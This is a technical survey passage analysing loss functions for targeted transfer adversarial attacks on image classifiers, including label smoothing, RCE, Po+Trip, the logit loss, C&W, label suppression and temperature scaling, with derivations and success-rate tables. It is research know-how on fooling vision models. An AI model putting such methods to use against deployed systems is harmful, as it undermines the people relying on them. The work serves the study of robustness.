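The argument for positive smoothing is an analogy with training. Szegedy and colleagues smoothed labels to reduce overfitting in classifiers, and Su and colleagues' weight-deletion test showed that a targeted image can overfit its surrogate in a similar way. Once the surrogate assigns the target label 90% probability, further gains may come from quirks that no other network shares. A cap on that probability would stop the attack from exploiting them.

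Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Fuzziness-tuned*, make a related argument about untargeted attacks, which are meant to lower the true class's logit. They suppose that lowering it past some threshold on the surrogate does no more damage to the features the victim uses, and may even reduce the damage, because the two networks differ in structure. Their measurements don't support this very well. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, dividing the logits by a temperature above 1 lowered the true class's logit more than cross-entropy did, and the resulting images transferred better.

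Positive label smoothing pushes down some competing classes but raises others. The smoothed loss is lowest only when all the non-target classes are equally probable, so the attack pushes down any that stand out. This could help if a distant rival on the surrogate is a close one on the victim. But the attack also raises the least probable classes. With 1,000 classes and s = 0.1, it raises every class whose probability is below 0.0001, and the victim's strongest competitor could easily be one of them. Negative smoothing is the better choice for pushing down all competitors.

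The main argument against a cap is Weng and colleagues' view that a larger margin on the surrogate helps transfer. An untargeted experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports this view. They measured the true class's rank by logit among all 1,000 classes. On the surrogate, ResNet-50, cross-entropy pushed the true class to rank 807 on average, and RCE pushed it almost to last place. On the victim, VGG-16, the average rank was 214 with cross-entropy and 431 with RCE. Much of the extra distance on the surrogate therefore carried over to the victim.

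The extra distance made no difference to untargeted success on VGG-16, which was about 98.5% with either loss, because an untargeted attack only has to push one class out of first place. A targeted attack has to raise one class above 999 others on an unseen network, so a large margin helps it far more. The cap is probably a disadvantage at any value of s large enough to matter, though a mild cap might still help attacks that overfit badly.

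### The missing experiment, and the nearest substitute

No published experiment, at least up to mid-2024, appears to smooth the target label in a targeted transfer attack and compare different values of s, positive or negative. Attacks have generally used one-hot targets by default. According to the documentation for the *attacks module* of CleverHans, a software library for attacks, the original iterative method used hard labels and no label smoothing. Studies that combine smoothing with transfer usually smooth the model's training labels instead, as *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) did with its victim.

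Testing this would take little compute. The experiment would run the usual attack, with diverse inputs, momentum and translation invariance, at a few values of s on either side of zero, and record success rates at perhaps 20, 100 and 300 steps. If the analysis above is right, a positive s should do worse than cross-entropy as N grows, and the results for different negative values should converge.

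The results for RCE, the limiting case of negative smoothing, are the closest thing to a test of it. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images with ε = 16, a step size of 4 and 200 steps. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and all three standard additions, success on VGG-16 rose from 26.5% with cross-entropy to 59.8% with RCE. On DenseNet-121 it rose from 38.2% to 70.2%, and on Inception-v3, which was harder to fool with these images, from 3.4% to 9.3%. Failed attacks often came closer too, as the target's average rank on VGG-16 improved from about 46th to about 8th.

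Success on the surrogate fell slightly, from 100% to 98.9%, so a loss that always rewards a larger margin does not simply fit the surrogate more tightly. But the loss could not replace the other parts of the attack. Without momentum, diverse inputs and translation invariance, RCE reached only 2.4% on VGG-16, compared with 0.3% for cross-entropy.

When Zhang and colleagues used DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, they also included the C&W loss. These are the targeted success rates in percent:

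| Loss | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 15.7 | 10.9 | 7.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Poincaré distance with triplet term | 17.8 | 10.3 | 8.9 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| C&W | 38.3 | 27.1 | 23.7 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| RCE | 45.5 | 39.8 | 29.5 | 14.3 | 8.9 |

RCE beat C&W on every victim, which fits the idea that an attack should work against all classes and not just the nearest one. But C&W's own results are hard to explain by direction alone. It concentrates on competitors even more narrowly than cross-entropy does, yet it more than doubled cross-entropy's success rate on all five victims. Its derivatives do not shrink, but that shouldn't matter with the normalised form of momentum that the paper gives. Rounding error might account for some of the difference. Whatever the cause, much of RCE's advantage over cross-entropy may be unrelated to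 working against many classes.

The gain also varied with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, with only momentum added, RCE raised targeted success by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the victim. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy already succeeded on 88% to 96% of images, and RCE added 1 to 3 points. These results suggest that a strongly negative s would help on datasets with many classes. They are much weaker evidence about s = −0.01 or s = −0.1, where cross-entropy still governs the early steps.

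### Soft targets in other attacks

*Adversarial Distillation for Ordered Top-k Attacks* (Zhang and Wu, 2019) attacks a single known network using a target very close to a positively smoothed label. The attack aims to control the order of the network's top predictions, and Zhang and Wu describe their target distribution as similar in spirit to label smoothing. They assign a logit of 10 to the target class and much smaller logits to the other classes, with slightly higher values for classes whose names are similar in meaning to the target's, and then apply softmax. Without the similarity adjustment, the result with 1,000 classes is exactly a smoothed label with s ≈ 0.043, whose margin cap is 10.

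The printed loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is not quite smoothed cross-entropy, because it takes the surrogate's probabilities and the target distribution in the opposite order. Both losses reach their minimum at the same point, but their gradients differ on the way there.

In the usual single-target case, both this attack and the C&W attack succeeded on nearly every image, so Zhang and Wu compared perturbation sizes instead. On ResNet-50, with nine searches of 30 optimisation steps each, the average Euclidean length was 0.70 for the soft target and 1.27 for C&W. With 1,000 steps per search, the lengths were 0.47 and 0.52, so the soft target's main advantage was that it found small perturbations in fewer steps. Zhang and Wu did not test transfer or compare the soft target with a one-hot label under the same loss. A soft target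 evidently doesn't prevent an efficient white-box attack, but these results are weak evidence about transfer, where the attacker usually uses the whole perturbation budget to get as deep into the target class as possible.

At s = 1, the label is completely uniform. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, used this label in their smooth targeted attack based on gradient (STG). They used STG to train a defence, a classifier with an extra "NULL" output for tampered inputs. STG computed one gradient toward a label with 1/K for every valid class and zero for NULL, picked the pixels where a change would lower the loss most, and set each to its minimum or maximum value. The classifier learned to give the resulting image a high NULL probability, depending on how many pixels had changed.

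Despite its name, STG has no chosen class. Its loss is lowest when all the valid classes are equally likely, so it produces ambiguous images. This suits a defence that has to learn about many directions around each training image at once.

Hosseini and colleagues ran targeted transfer tests, but these didn't measure the effect of STG or smoothing. They used a method that changes one pixel at a time toward a single hard label. On handwritten digits, with a surrogate trained on only 100 labelled examples, its targeted success rate was 66% when it changed 10% of the pixels and 78% when it changed 20%.

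The "fuzziness-tuned" attack by Yang and colleagues changes the balance between classes differently. Its confidence scaling multiplies only the true class's logit by a factor κ before softmax. In ordinary cross-entropy, the true class accounts for half of the derivatives' total size. Confidence scaling changes this share to κ/(κ + 1), or two thirds for κ = 2. Negative smoothing keeps it at half and changes only how the other half is distributed among the remaining classes.

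In a targeted attack, the factor would multiply the target's logit, and the direction in feature space would be

κ W_t − Σ_{i≠t} r_i W_i

The shares r_i do not depend on κ, so the attack would put more weight on the target but still concentrate on the same few competitors. When κ is above 1 and the target's logit is positive, the scaled probability reaches 1 at a smaller margin, so the gradient would shrink sooner than with ordinary cross-entropy. For very large κ, the direction approaches W_t, which is also close to the direction under negative smoothing on typical ImageNet networks.

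Nobody seems to have tested this version. Yang and colleagues evaluated confidence scaling on untargeted attacks, with ε = 8 and at most ten steps. On CIFAR-10, with VGG-16 as the surrogate, the full method raised average success on five victims from 71.8% to 84.5% for one underlying attack and from 77.8% to 88.4% for another. On ImageNet, the same two attacks gained between 1.6 and 4.1 points. These gains may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers chose κ and the temperature based on success on the victims, which a real attacker could not do.

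In their one targeted transfer test, from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they varied only the temperature. As the temperature rose, the targeted success rate climbed toward RCE's.

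## Losses that act on the raw logits

An attacker can leave out softmax and build the loss directly from the logits. Li and colleagues did this in 2020 with a distance from hyperbolic geometry. A year later, Zhao and colleagues showed that attacks transfer much better when the loss simply raises the target's logit. This loss does not hold the other logits down, and later work has tried to do that while keeping the improved transfer.

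### Po+Trip

The Poincaré ball is a model of hyperbolic space in which every point lies inside a ball of radius 1 and distances grow without limit toward the surface. Li and colleagues turn the surrogate's logits z and the one-hot target label y_t into two points in this ball:

u = z / ‖z‖₁,  v = max(y_t − ξ, 0)

Here ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the logits' absolute values. An unmodified one-hot label would lie on the surface, infinitely far from every point inside, so they first subtract ξ = 0.0001. The loss is the distance between the two points:

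L_Po = arccosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

As u approaches the surface, 1 − ‖u‖² shrinks, so the distance changes faster. This is meant to enlarge the loss's gradient near the target.

With 1,000 classes, however, u stays close to the centre of the ball. Zhang, Benz and colleagues found that the absolute values of ResNet-50's logits add up to about 1,800, so even a target logit of 40 is about 2% of the total. If the other logits roughly follow a bell curve, the length of u is about 0.04, and raising the target's logit from 0 to 40 lowers the loss only from about 9.91 to 9.86. This matches Zhao and colleagues' plot of the loss during attacks on ResNet-50, which stayed almost flat, with a small oscillation. Li and colleagues' own plot shows the gradient growing only mildly over 20 steps.

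This far from the surface, the loss behaves much like −z_t / ‖z‖₁, so it decreases as the target's logit becomes a larger share of the summed absolute logits. Doubling every logit leaves that share unchanged, so the attack gains nothing from scaling all the logits up together. When the target's logit is 20, the loss also pulls each other logit toward zero, about a hundredth as hard as it pushes the target's logit up. This may help explain why Weng and colleagues saw the top logits fall together late in the attack, as they did under cross-entropy.

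The second part of Po+Trip is a triplet loss, a type of loss that compares an item's distance to a desired match with its distance to an undesired one. Li and colleagues added it because some targeted images stayed so close to their original class that the victim still classified them correctly. The distance they use is one minus the cosine of the angle between the logits and a label:

D(z, y) = 1 − |z · y| / (‖z‖₂ ‖y‖₂)

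L_Trip = [ D(z, y_t) − D(z, y_o) + γ ]₊

L = L_Po + λ · L_Trip

The label y_o is the one-hot label of the original class, and the brackets with a plus sign replace negative values with zero. Li and colleagues set γ = 0.007 and λ = 0.01. Because the labels are one-hot, the triplet term simplifies to

L_Trip = [ (|z_o| − |z_t|) / ‖z‖₂ + γ ]₊

With positive logits of the size ResNet-50 produces, ‖z‖₂ is roughly 75, so the term drops to zero and stops suppressing the original class once the target's logit exceeds the original class's by about 0.5. Its early gradients may still have some effect, because the momentum Li and colleagues use keeps past gradients at full weight.

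They built images on five networks and tested them on a sixth. With diverse inputs, adding the triplet term to the Poincaré distance raised the average targeted success rate from 35.9% to 38.0%. With translation invariance, the rate was 30.6% for cross-entropy, 38.3% for the distance alone and 39.4% for both terms, so most of the gain came from the distance. Against three adversarially trained networks, the full loss raised the translation-invariant attack's success rate by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

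Zhao and colleagues object that the growing gradient makes the attack overshoot the minimum, but this does not apply to an attack with a fixed step size. The gradient should not grow much on ImageNet networks anyway, although *On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) also lists gradient amplification as a defect of Po+Trip. A more plausible weakness is that the loss does not depend on the overall scale of the logits.

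### The logit loss

Zhao and colleagues' replacement drops everything except the target's own score:

L_Logit = −z_t

The logit loss has a derivative of −1 with respect to the target's logit and 0 with respect to every other logit. Its success has been credited to this constant gradient, which lets the attack keep improving after cross-entropy has levelled off. But the attack discards the gradient's size, so with a single surrogate the advantage must come mainly from the gradient's direction. In the surrogate's feature space, the descent direction of the logit loss is always W_t, the target's weight vector, whichever classes are competing. Unlike cross-entropy, the logit loss also falls when all the logits rise by the same amount.

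Zhao and colleagues compared the three losses on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images with ε = 16, a step size of 2 and all three standard additions. These are the targeted success rates, in percent, after 300 iterations:

| Surrogate | Victim | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 42.6 | 54.7 | 72.5 |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 30.4 | 34.4 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
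| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 19.4 | 14.7 | 43.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 38.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 11.2 |
| VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 13.2 |
| VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet-121 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

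The logit loss did best in all twelve pairings, though much of its lead appeared only in long runs. Po+Trip clearly beat cross-entropy when ResNet-50 was the surrogate, but did worse than cross-entropy on every victim when DenseNet-121 was the surrogate. No loss made Inception-v3 a good surrogate or an easy victim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are better surrogates because they have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past later layers.

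A test with universal perturbations suggests what the logit loss adds to an image. Zhao and colleagues started from a plain grey image, computed one perturbation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and added each perturbation to all 1,000 photographs. VGG-16 classified 20.1% of the resulting images as the target class with cross-entropy and 65.9% with the logit loss. For ResNet-50, the rates were 9.2% and 22.8%. A perturbation that works on so many unrelated photographs has to carry features of the target class itself, which are also the features most likely to transfer.

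Po+Trip did much better when Zhao and colleagues removed the perturbation bound, left out momentum and started from random noise. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it reached 88.1%, compared with 84.1% for the logit loss and 69.3% for cross-entropy. On VGG-16, the logit loss reached 74.2%, Po+Trip 67.8% and cross-entropy 54.1%. Po+Trip's weakness therefore depends partly on the rest of the attack, but the experiment changed several settings at once, so it doesn't show which one matters.

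In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues again found that the logit loss outperformed Po+Trip, but success rates were much lower. From ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the logit loss reached 22.8% and Po+Trip 5.0% after 300 iterations. Their published averages, 14.8% and 11.6%, understate the gap because they include success on the surrogate. The averages over just the twelve victims, including defended networks, are 11.2% and 4.3%.

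### Why the Carlini–Wagner loss does worse

Unlike the logit loss, the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) loss compares the target with its strongest competitor:

L_CW = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

The constant κ sets the margin at which the attack stops widening the gap. Until then the gradient doesn't shrink, so if a steady gradient were all that mattered, C&W should do about as well as the logit loss.

Instead, it did much worse at every κ that Zhao and colleagues tried. Raising κ improved results up to a point, then made them worse. Removing the cap gave about the same result as a well-chosen κ, so the cap does not explain the worse performance.

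The direction of the gradient is a better explanation. If class j is the strongest competitor, a C&W step points along W_t − W_j. Suppose the target is a bulbul and the competitor is a jay, another songbird. The surrogate probably recognises both partly by feathers and beaks, so subtracting one weight vector from the other cancels much of the weight on these shared features. This leaves the features that this particular network uses to distinguish a bulbul from a jay, and another network may use different ones. The strongest competitor can also change between steps, which would change the direction abruptly.

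Zhao and colleagues took C&W's poor results as a sign that suppressing other classes is unnecessary. But C&W gives a single competing class the same weight as the target, and Zhao and colleagues did not try a lighter penalty spread over several classes.

### What the logit loss leaves uncontrolled

Weng and colleagues tracked the top three logits on ResNet-50 and found that the logit loss kept raising the target's logit and its margin throughout the attack. The loss also considerably raised the logits of the two strongest competing classes.

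The last layer shows why. A small step along W_t changes the features by η · W_t, where η is the size of the step, and this changes the logit of class i by

Δz_i = η · (W_i · W_t)

The logit of every class whose weight vector points partly in the same direction as the target's therefore rises too. If W_t · W_t = 1 and W_i · W_t = 0.6, class i's logit rises by 6 when the target's rises by 10, so the margin widens by only 4. ResNet-50's logits add up to nearly zero, so other classes' logits fall as those of related classes rise. Because the mean logit stays near zero, subtracting it from the target's, as relative cross-entropy does, has little effect. To hold competing logits down, a loss has to act specifically on the ones that rise.

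The logit loss doesn't require the target's logit to exceed those of the other classes, even on the surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the surrogate, ResNet-50, assigned the target label to only 57.2% of the images made with this loss, compared with 100% for Po+Trip. Increases in the other classes' logits could explain some of these failures, but probably not all, because Weng and colleagues' attack, whose loss keeps the softmax and so compares the target with the other classes, did no better, at 56.5%. The version of the surrogate may also matter, since Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation.

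Another problem is that an attack can suppress the original class on the surrogate yet leave it with a high probability on the victim. In *Enhancing Targeted Transferability via Suppressing High-Confidence Labels*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked a photograph of a bulbul with "church" as the target. The probability of "bulbul" fell from 0.96 to 0.0 on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but was still 0.87 on the victim, Inception-v3.

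They also split the other labels, excluding the original class, into those ResNet-50 ranked 2 to 500 and those it ranked 501 to 1,000. On three victims, the higher-ranked half had higher average probabilities for both clean and attacked images. Halves this large identify dangerous competitors only crudely, but the result suggests that the surrogate's ranking gives some information about which classes will compete with the target on the victim.

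### Suppressing selected labels

Zeng and colleagues first add a light penalty on the original class's logit:

L = −(z_t − β₁ · z_o), with β₁ = 0.2

The attack uses this loss for the first 150 of 200 iterations. It then picks the ten other labels with the highest probabilities on the partly finished image and adds up their logits, h = Σ z_i. For the last 50 iterations, it also lowers h.

Lowering h directly could hurt the target. If the target is "bulbul", labels such as "jay" and "jacamar" may be among the ten, and they share features with it. Zeng and colleagues therefore remove the part of h's gradient that lies along the gradient of L:

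g⊥ = ∇h − ( (∇h · ∇L) / ‖∇L‖² ) · ∇L

The attack then uses ∇L + β₂ · g⊥, with β₂ = 0.5. Because g⊥ is orthogonal to ∇L, a small step along −g⊥ lowers the ten competing logits and, to first order, leaves L unchanged.

Taking the sign breaks this guarantee. Suppose an image has two pixels, with ∇L = (−4, 1) and ∇h = (−5, −3). The projection gives g⊥ = (−1, −4), and the combined gradient is (−4.5, −1). The attack now raises both pixels, whereas with ∇L alone it would raise the first and lower the second. The results per unit of step size are:

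| Gradient used | Pixel changes | Change in L | Change in h |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇L alone | +1, −1 | −5 | −2 |
| ∇L + 0.5 · g⊥ | +1, +1 | −3 | −8 |

The competitors fall much further, but L improves less, because the attack loses some progress on L whenever the extra term flips the sign of a pixel's update. The projection can reduce how much progress is lost but can't prevent it entirely, and the momentum and blurring in the full attack also disturb the right angle that the projection creates.

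The measured gains are modest. These are targeted success rates in percent after 200 iterations, with all three standard additions:

| Surrogate → victim | Cross-entropy | Logit | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 44.9 | 70.0 | 74.9 |
| ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | 30.5 | 61.9 | 63.5 |
| ResNet-50 → Inception-v3 | 3.9 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 19.0 | 42.6 | 48.1 |
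| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 11.3 | 37.1 | 40.5 |
| VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | 0.3 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | 0.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

Adding a light penalty on other labels raises the average over all twelve pairings from 21.8% with the logit loss alone to 23.3%. Switching from cross-entropy to the logit loss matters far more than this added suppression. But the gains of around five points on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 are evidence against Zhao and colleagues' view that suppression is unnecessary. A light penalty can help, even though C&W's full-weight penalty did harm.

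*Everywhere Attack*, which has the same first author, retested label suppression and added Swin, a vision transformer, as a victim. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, suppression raised success on Swin from 13.4% to 17.1%, but with DenseNet-121 it lowered success from 10.5% to 9.3%. Adding suppression to the paper's own scheme, which attacks random blocks of the image along with the whole, raised average success from 49.7% to 54.0% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate but lowered it from 15.2% to 14.2% with VGG-16. The value of suppression seems to depend on how well the surrogate predicts which classes compete with the target in the victim.

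*On Single-Model Transferable Targeted Attacks* proposes two related remedies for a problem with the plain logit loss, which is that the original class's logit may rise because nothing suppresses it. The balanced logit loss raises the target's logit and holds down the original's, much as Zeng and colleagues do in their first 150 iterations.

The other remedy, the adversarial optimisation scheme, transforms the logits before they enter the loss. It is meant to correct both the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy and the growing gradient of Po+Trip, and the paper reports considerable improvements in targeted transfer. In a sign-based attack, those improvements probably come from a change in the gradient's direction, because changing the gaps between logits changes how much weight softmax gives each competing class.

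### Competition during the attack

Clean feature mixup (CFM) adds competition while the attack builds the image, instead of penalising competing logits. At each step, it randomly mixes features of other, unaltered images into the surrogate's layers, so the target's features have to prevail over them. In *Everywhere Attack*'s comparison with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, CFM averaged 60.9% on four victims, against 38.6% for the logit loss and 40.9% for label suppression.

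From results like these, Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the final logits. Their figures support this only for CFM, which averages 32.4% over the twelve victims, compared with 11.2% for the logit loss. An attack that fine-tunes the image's features in a middle layer averages 6.3%. They also count Po+Trip as a feature-based attack, although both of its terms use the logits.

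*AIM* (2025) trains a generator network to produce the altered images, using one loss on the logits and another on mid-layer features. The contrastive logits loss moves the surrogate's output toward the target label. Because logits are closely tied to the surrogate's own decision boundary, the second loss moves the image's mid-layer features toward those of images from the target class.

*Enhancing Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Inverse Target Gradient Competition* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines competition with explicit separation from other classes. The attack builds a targeted and an untargeted image in parallel. In each round, inverse target gradient competition uses gradients from the untargeted attack to hinder the targeted one, so the targeted perturbation has to withstand interference. Spatial distance stretching then moves the image within the surrogate's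 latent space (its internal representation of images), deeper into the target class's region and away from the regions of other classes. The reported gains over earlier competition-based attacks are 16.1% on convolutional networks and 21.4% on vision transformers.

Their appendix shows roughly what each part contributes. The table gives the average targeted success rate, in percent, on eleven victim models, and every attack uses diverse inputs.

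| Surrogate | CFM | CFM with distance stretching | Gradient competition with distance stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46.0 | 53.7 | 61.7 |
| VGG-16 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 20.9 |
| MobileNet-v3 | 26.5 | 29.2 | 36.0 |
| RegNet | 47.9 | 56.6 | 63.2 |

Stretching added between 1.1 and 8.7 points to CFM. Replacing feature mixing with gradient competition added another 6.6 to 12.6 points. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, stretching raised success on VGG-16 itself from 86.3% to 99.6% but barely changed the average on the victim networks. Separating the target from its competitors on one network can evidently leave them almost as close as before on others.

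The full method also needs much more computation than CFM (5.7 seconds per image compared with 0.42), which may explain some of its lead. Its lead is smaller over block shuffle and rotation (BSR), an input transformation that takes 4.5 seconds. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and diverse inputs added to both, the full method averages 61.7% and BSR averages 58.6%. BSR does better on some victims, including VGG-16, where it reaches 90.3% compared with 79.3% for the full method.

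## Dividing the logits by a temperature or a margin

An attacker can also keep softmax and cross-entropy but first divide every logit by a temperature T. Weng and colleagues took this idea from knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to match the softened predictions of a larger one. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, raising T from 1 to 5 increased the success rate from 42.7% to 77.8%, somewhat above that of the logit loss. They also tried a temperature set from the logit margin at each step and a loss based on the angle between the image's features and the target class's weight vector.

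### Softening the prediction instead of the label

Label smoothing changes the label and leaves the surrogate's probabilities alone. Temperature does the reverse. The label stays one-hot, and the probabilities become

p̂_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Label smoothing and dividing the logits by a temperature both make a distribution more even, but they differ late in an attack. A positively smoothed label gives the target a probability below 1, so once the predicted probability p̂_t exceeds that value, the attack starts to push the target's logit back down. With a one-hot label, p̂_t stays below 1 at every finite margin, so the attack never pushes the target's logit down, whatever the temperature.

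The loss at temperature T is

L_T = −z_t/T + log Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

Its derivative is (p̂_t − 1)/T for the target's logit and p̂_i/T for each other logit. The gradient with respect to the surrogate's features φ follows by the same steps as for ordinary cross-entropy:

∂L_T/∂φ = −(1/T) · Σ_i p̂_i (W_t − W_i) = −((1 − p̂_t)/T) · (W_t − Σ_{i≠t} r̂_i W_i)

Here r̂_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_{j≠t} exp(z_j/T) is class i's share of the softened non-target probability.

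Suppose there are 1,000 classes and the target's logit is 20 above all the others, which are equal. At T = 1, p_t is 0.999998 and the derivative for the target's logit is about −0.000002. At T = 5, the margin in the softmax is 4, so p̂_t is about 0.05 and the derivative is −0.19, roughly 90,000 times as large.

Weng and colleagues base their argument on this difference in size. They reason that if the margin levels off at some value under cross-entropy, dividing the logits by T should make it level off at T times that value, or about 50 for T = 5. On ResNet-50, the target's logit and its margin kept rising over 300 steps at both T = 5 and T = 20.

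But a sign-based attack ignores the gradient's size, and in this example the gradient's direction is the same at both temperatures because the 999 competitors always have equal weights. Temperature changes the direction only when the competing logits differ, as in the earlier example, where the target's logit is 20, one competitor's is 12 and the other 998 are 0.

| T | p̂_t | Strongest competitor's share | Share of the other 998 together |
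|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9997 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.940 | 28.8% | 71.2% |
| 5 | 0.051 | 1.1% | 98.9% |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At T = 1, nearly all of the attack's weight goes to pushing down one class. At T = 5, the attack still pushes that class down 11 times as hard as any other single class, but the other 998 classes together receive nearly all the weight.

With the gradient's size set aside, each step tries to raise

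z_t − T · log Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i/T)

The second term is a soft maximum of the competing logits. As T falls toward zero, this term approaches the highest competing logit, and the loss becomes the C&W loss without a cap. As T rises, the term approaches the average competing logit plus a constant. The temperature therefore controls how many competing logits the attack pushes down.

### Why a high temperature resembles the logit loss

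When T is very large, every p̂_i is close to 1/K and the gradient becomes

∂L_T/∂φ ≈ −(1/T) · (W_t − W̄)

where W̄ is the average of all K weight vectors. Weng and colleagues assume that the weight vectors add up to roughly zero, which leaves −W_t/T. The gradient of the logit loss is −W_t. The sign function removes the factor 1/T, so the two losses should produce nearly the same image. Zhang and colleagues' finding that ResNet-50's logits add up to almost zero makes the assumption plausible for ordinary ImageNet networks. On a network where it fails, the limit is relative cross-entropy instead of the logit loss.

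Expanding the loss one order further shows what a merely moderate temperature adds:

L_T ≈ log K − (z_t − z̄)/T + Var(z)/(2T²)

Var(z), the variance of the logits, penalises any logit far from the mean, including those of competing classes that have risen along with the target. The plain logit loss has no such term. The approximation is accurate only while the differences between logits are small compared with T.

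Strongly negative label smoothing leads to the same direction, W_t − W̄. With a mildly negative s, the attack starts out like cross-entropy and turns toward that direction as p_t approaches 1, whereas with a fixed high temperature it starts close to that direction and can drift away as the logits grow. If the target's logit reaches 100, the strongest competitor's reaches 50 and the rest stay at 0, that competitor has 96% of the non-target probability at T = 5 but only about 1% at T = 20.

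This drift could explain why T = 5 beats the logit loss on some surrogates. The attack first builds up the target's features against all other classes at once, then concentrates on the few classes whose logits rose with the target's. Changing the temperature partway through the attack could test this.

### The temperature sweep

Weng and colleagues used the same images and attack settings as Zhao and colleagues, and averaged five runs. These are the targeted success rates in percent after 300 iterations:

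| T | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 | Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 11.0 | 6.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 42.7 | 29.1 | 18.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 36.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 47.5 | 6.9 | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 49.3 | 9.7 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
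| 20 | 74.3 | 63.6 | 46.2 | 11.1 | 13.8 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 72.7 | 62.9 | 44.8 | 11.4 | 14.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 44.7 | 11.3 | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 3.0 |

At T = 100, every result is within 1.2 points of the logit loss, as expected from the derivation. The logit loss also gives most of the gain over cross-entropy that comes from dividing by a temperature. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the logit loss scores 29.1 points higher than cross-entropy, and T = 5 adds another 6.0.

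With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the attack instead does best at T = 50 or with the logit loss, and T = 5 loses almost half of the successes on DenseNet-121. VGG-16 does not share whatever benefit ResNet-50 gets from the extra pressure on strong competitors. The strongest competing classes on VGG-16 may poorly predict which classes compete with the target on other networks.

The sharp drop at T = 0.5 is harder to explain by direction alone, because lowering T moves the loss toward C&W, which did much better than cross-entropy in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A rounding error may be partly responsible. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, showed that standard softmax code rounds the target logit's gradient to zero when that logit is much larger than the others, so the gradients no longer sum to zero. In a targeted attack, this would remove the term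 that raises the target logit but keep the terms that lower its competitors, and taking the sign of the gradient would not correct the direction.

With a single strong competitor and 32-bit arithmetic, the target's gradient should vanish at a gap of about 17 after the division, well below the gap at which underflow makes the whole gradient zero. Before the division, this gap is about 8 at T = 0.5, which an attack can easily reach, and more than 80 at T = 5. On images with unusually large margins, the same fault could contribute to the falling logits that Weng and colleagues saw at T = 1. Barron and colleagues examined training and distillation, so their work does not test this explanation, but repeating the low-temperature attacks with their corrected softmax would.

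### Choosing T without the victim

Weng and colleagues found the best temperatures by measuring success on the victims, which a real attacker cannot do. They then looked for a rule based on the surrogate. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, T = 10 worked best on all four victims, while T = 5 worked best on most victims for the deeper ResNet-50. For VGG-19, T = 20 was best on three of four victims, while VGG-16 did slightly better at T = 50. They conclude that shallower networks within a family need higher temperatures.

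Two pairs of networks are weak evidence for such a rule, especially since the results for VGG-16 barely change between T = 20 and T = 100. The scale of the logits may matter more than depth. If one network's logits were twice another's, T = 10 on the first would have the same effect as T = 5 on the second.

The best temperature also depends on the victim. These are the results with VGG-19 as the surrogate, again in percent after 300 iterations:

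| Victim | T = 1 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 43.1 | 90.5 | 93.1 | 90.9 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.9 | 10.6 | 15.9 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 15.8 |

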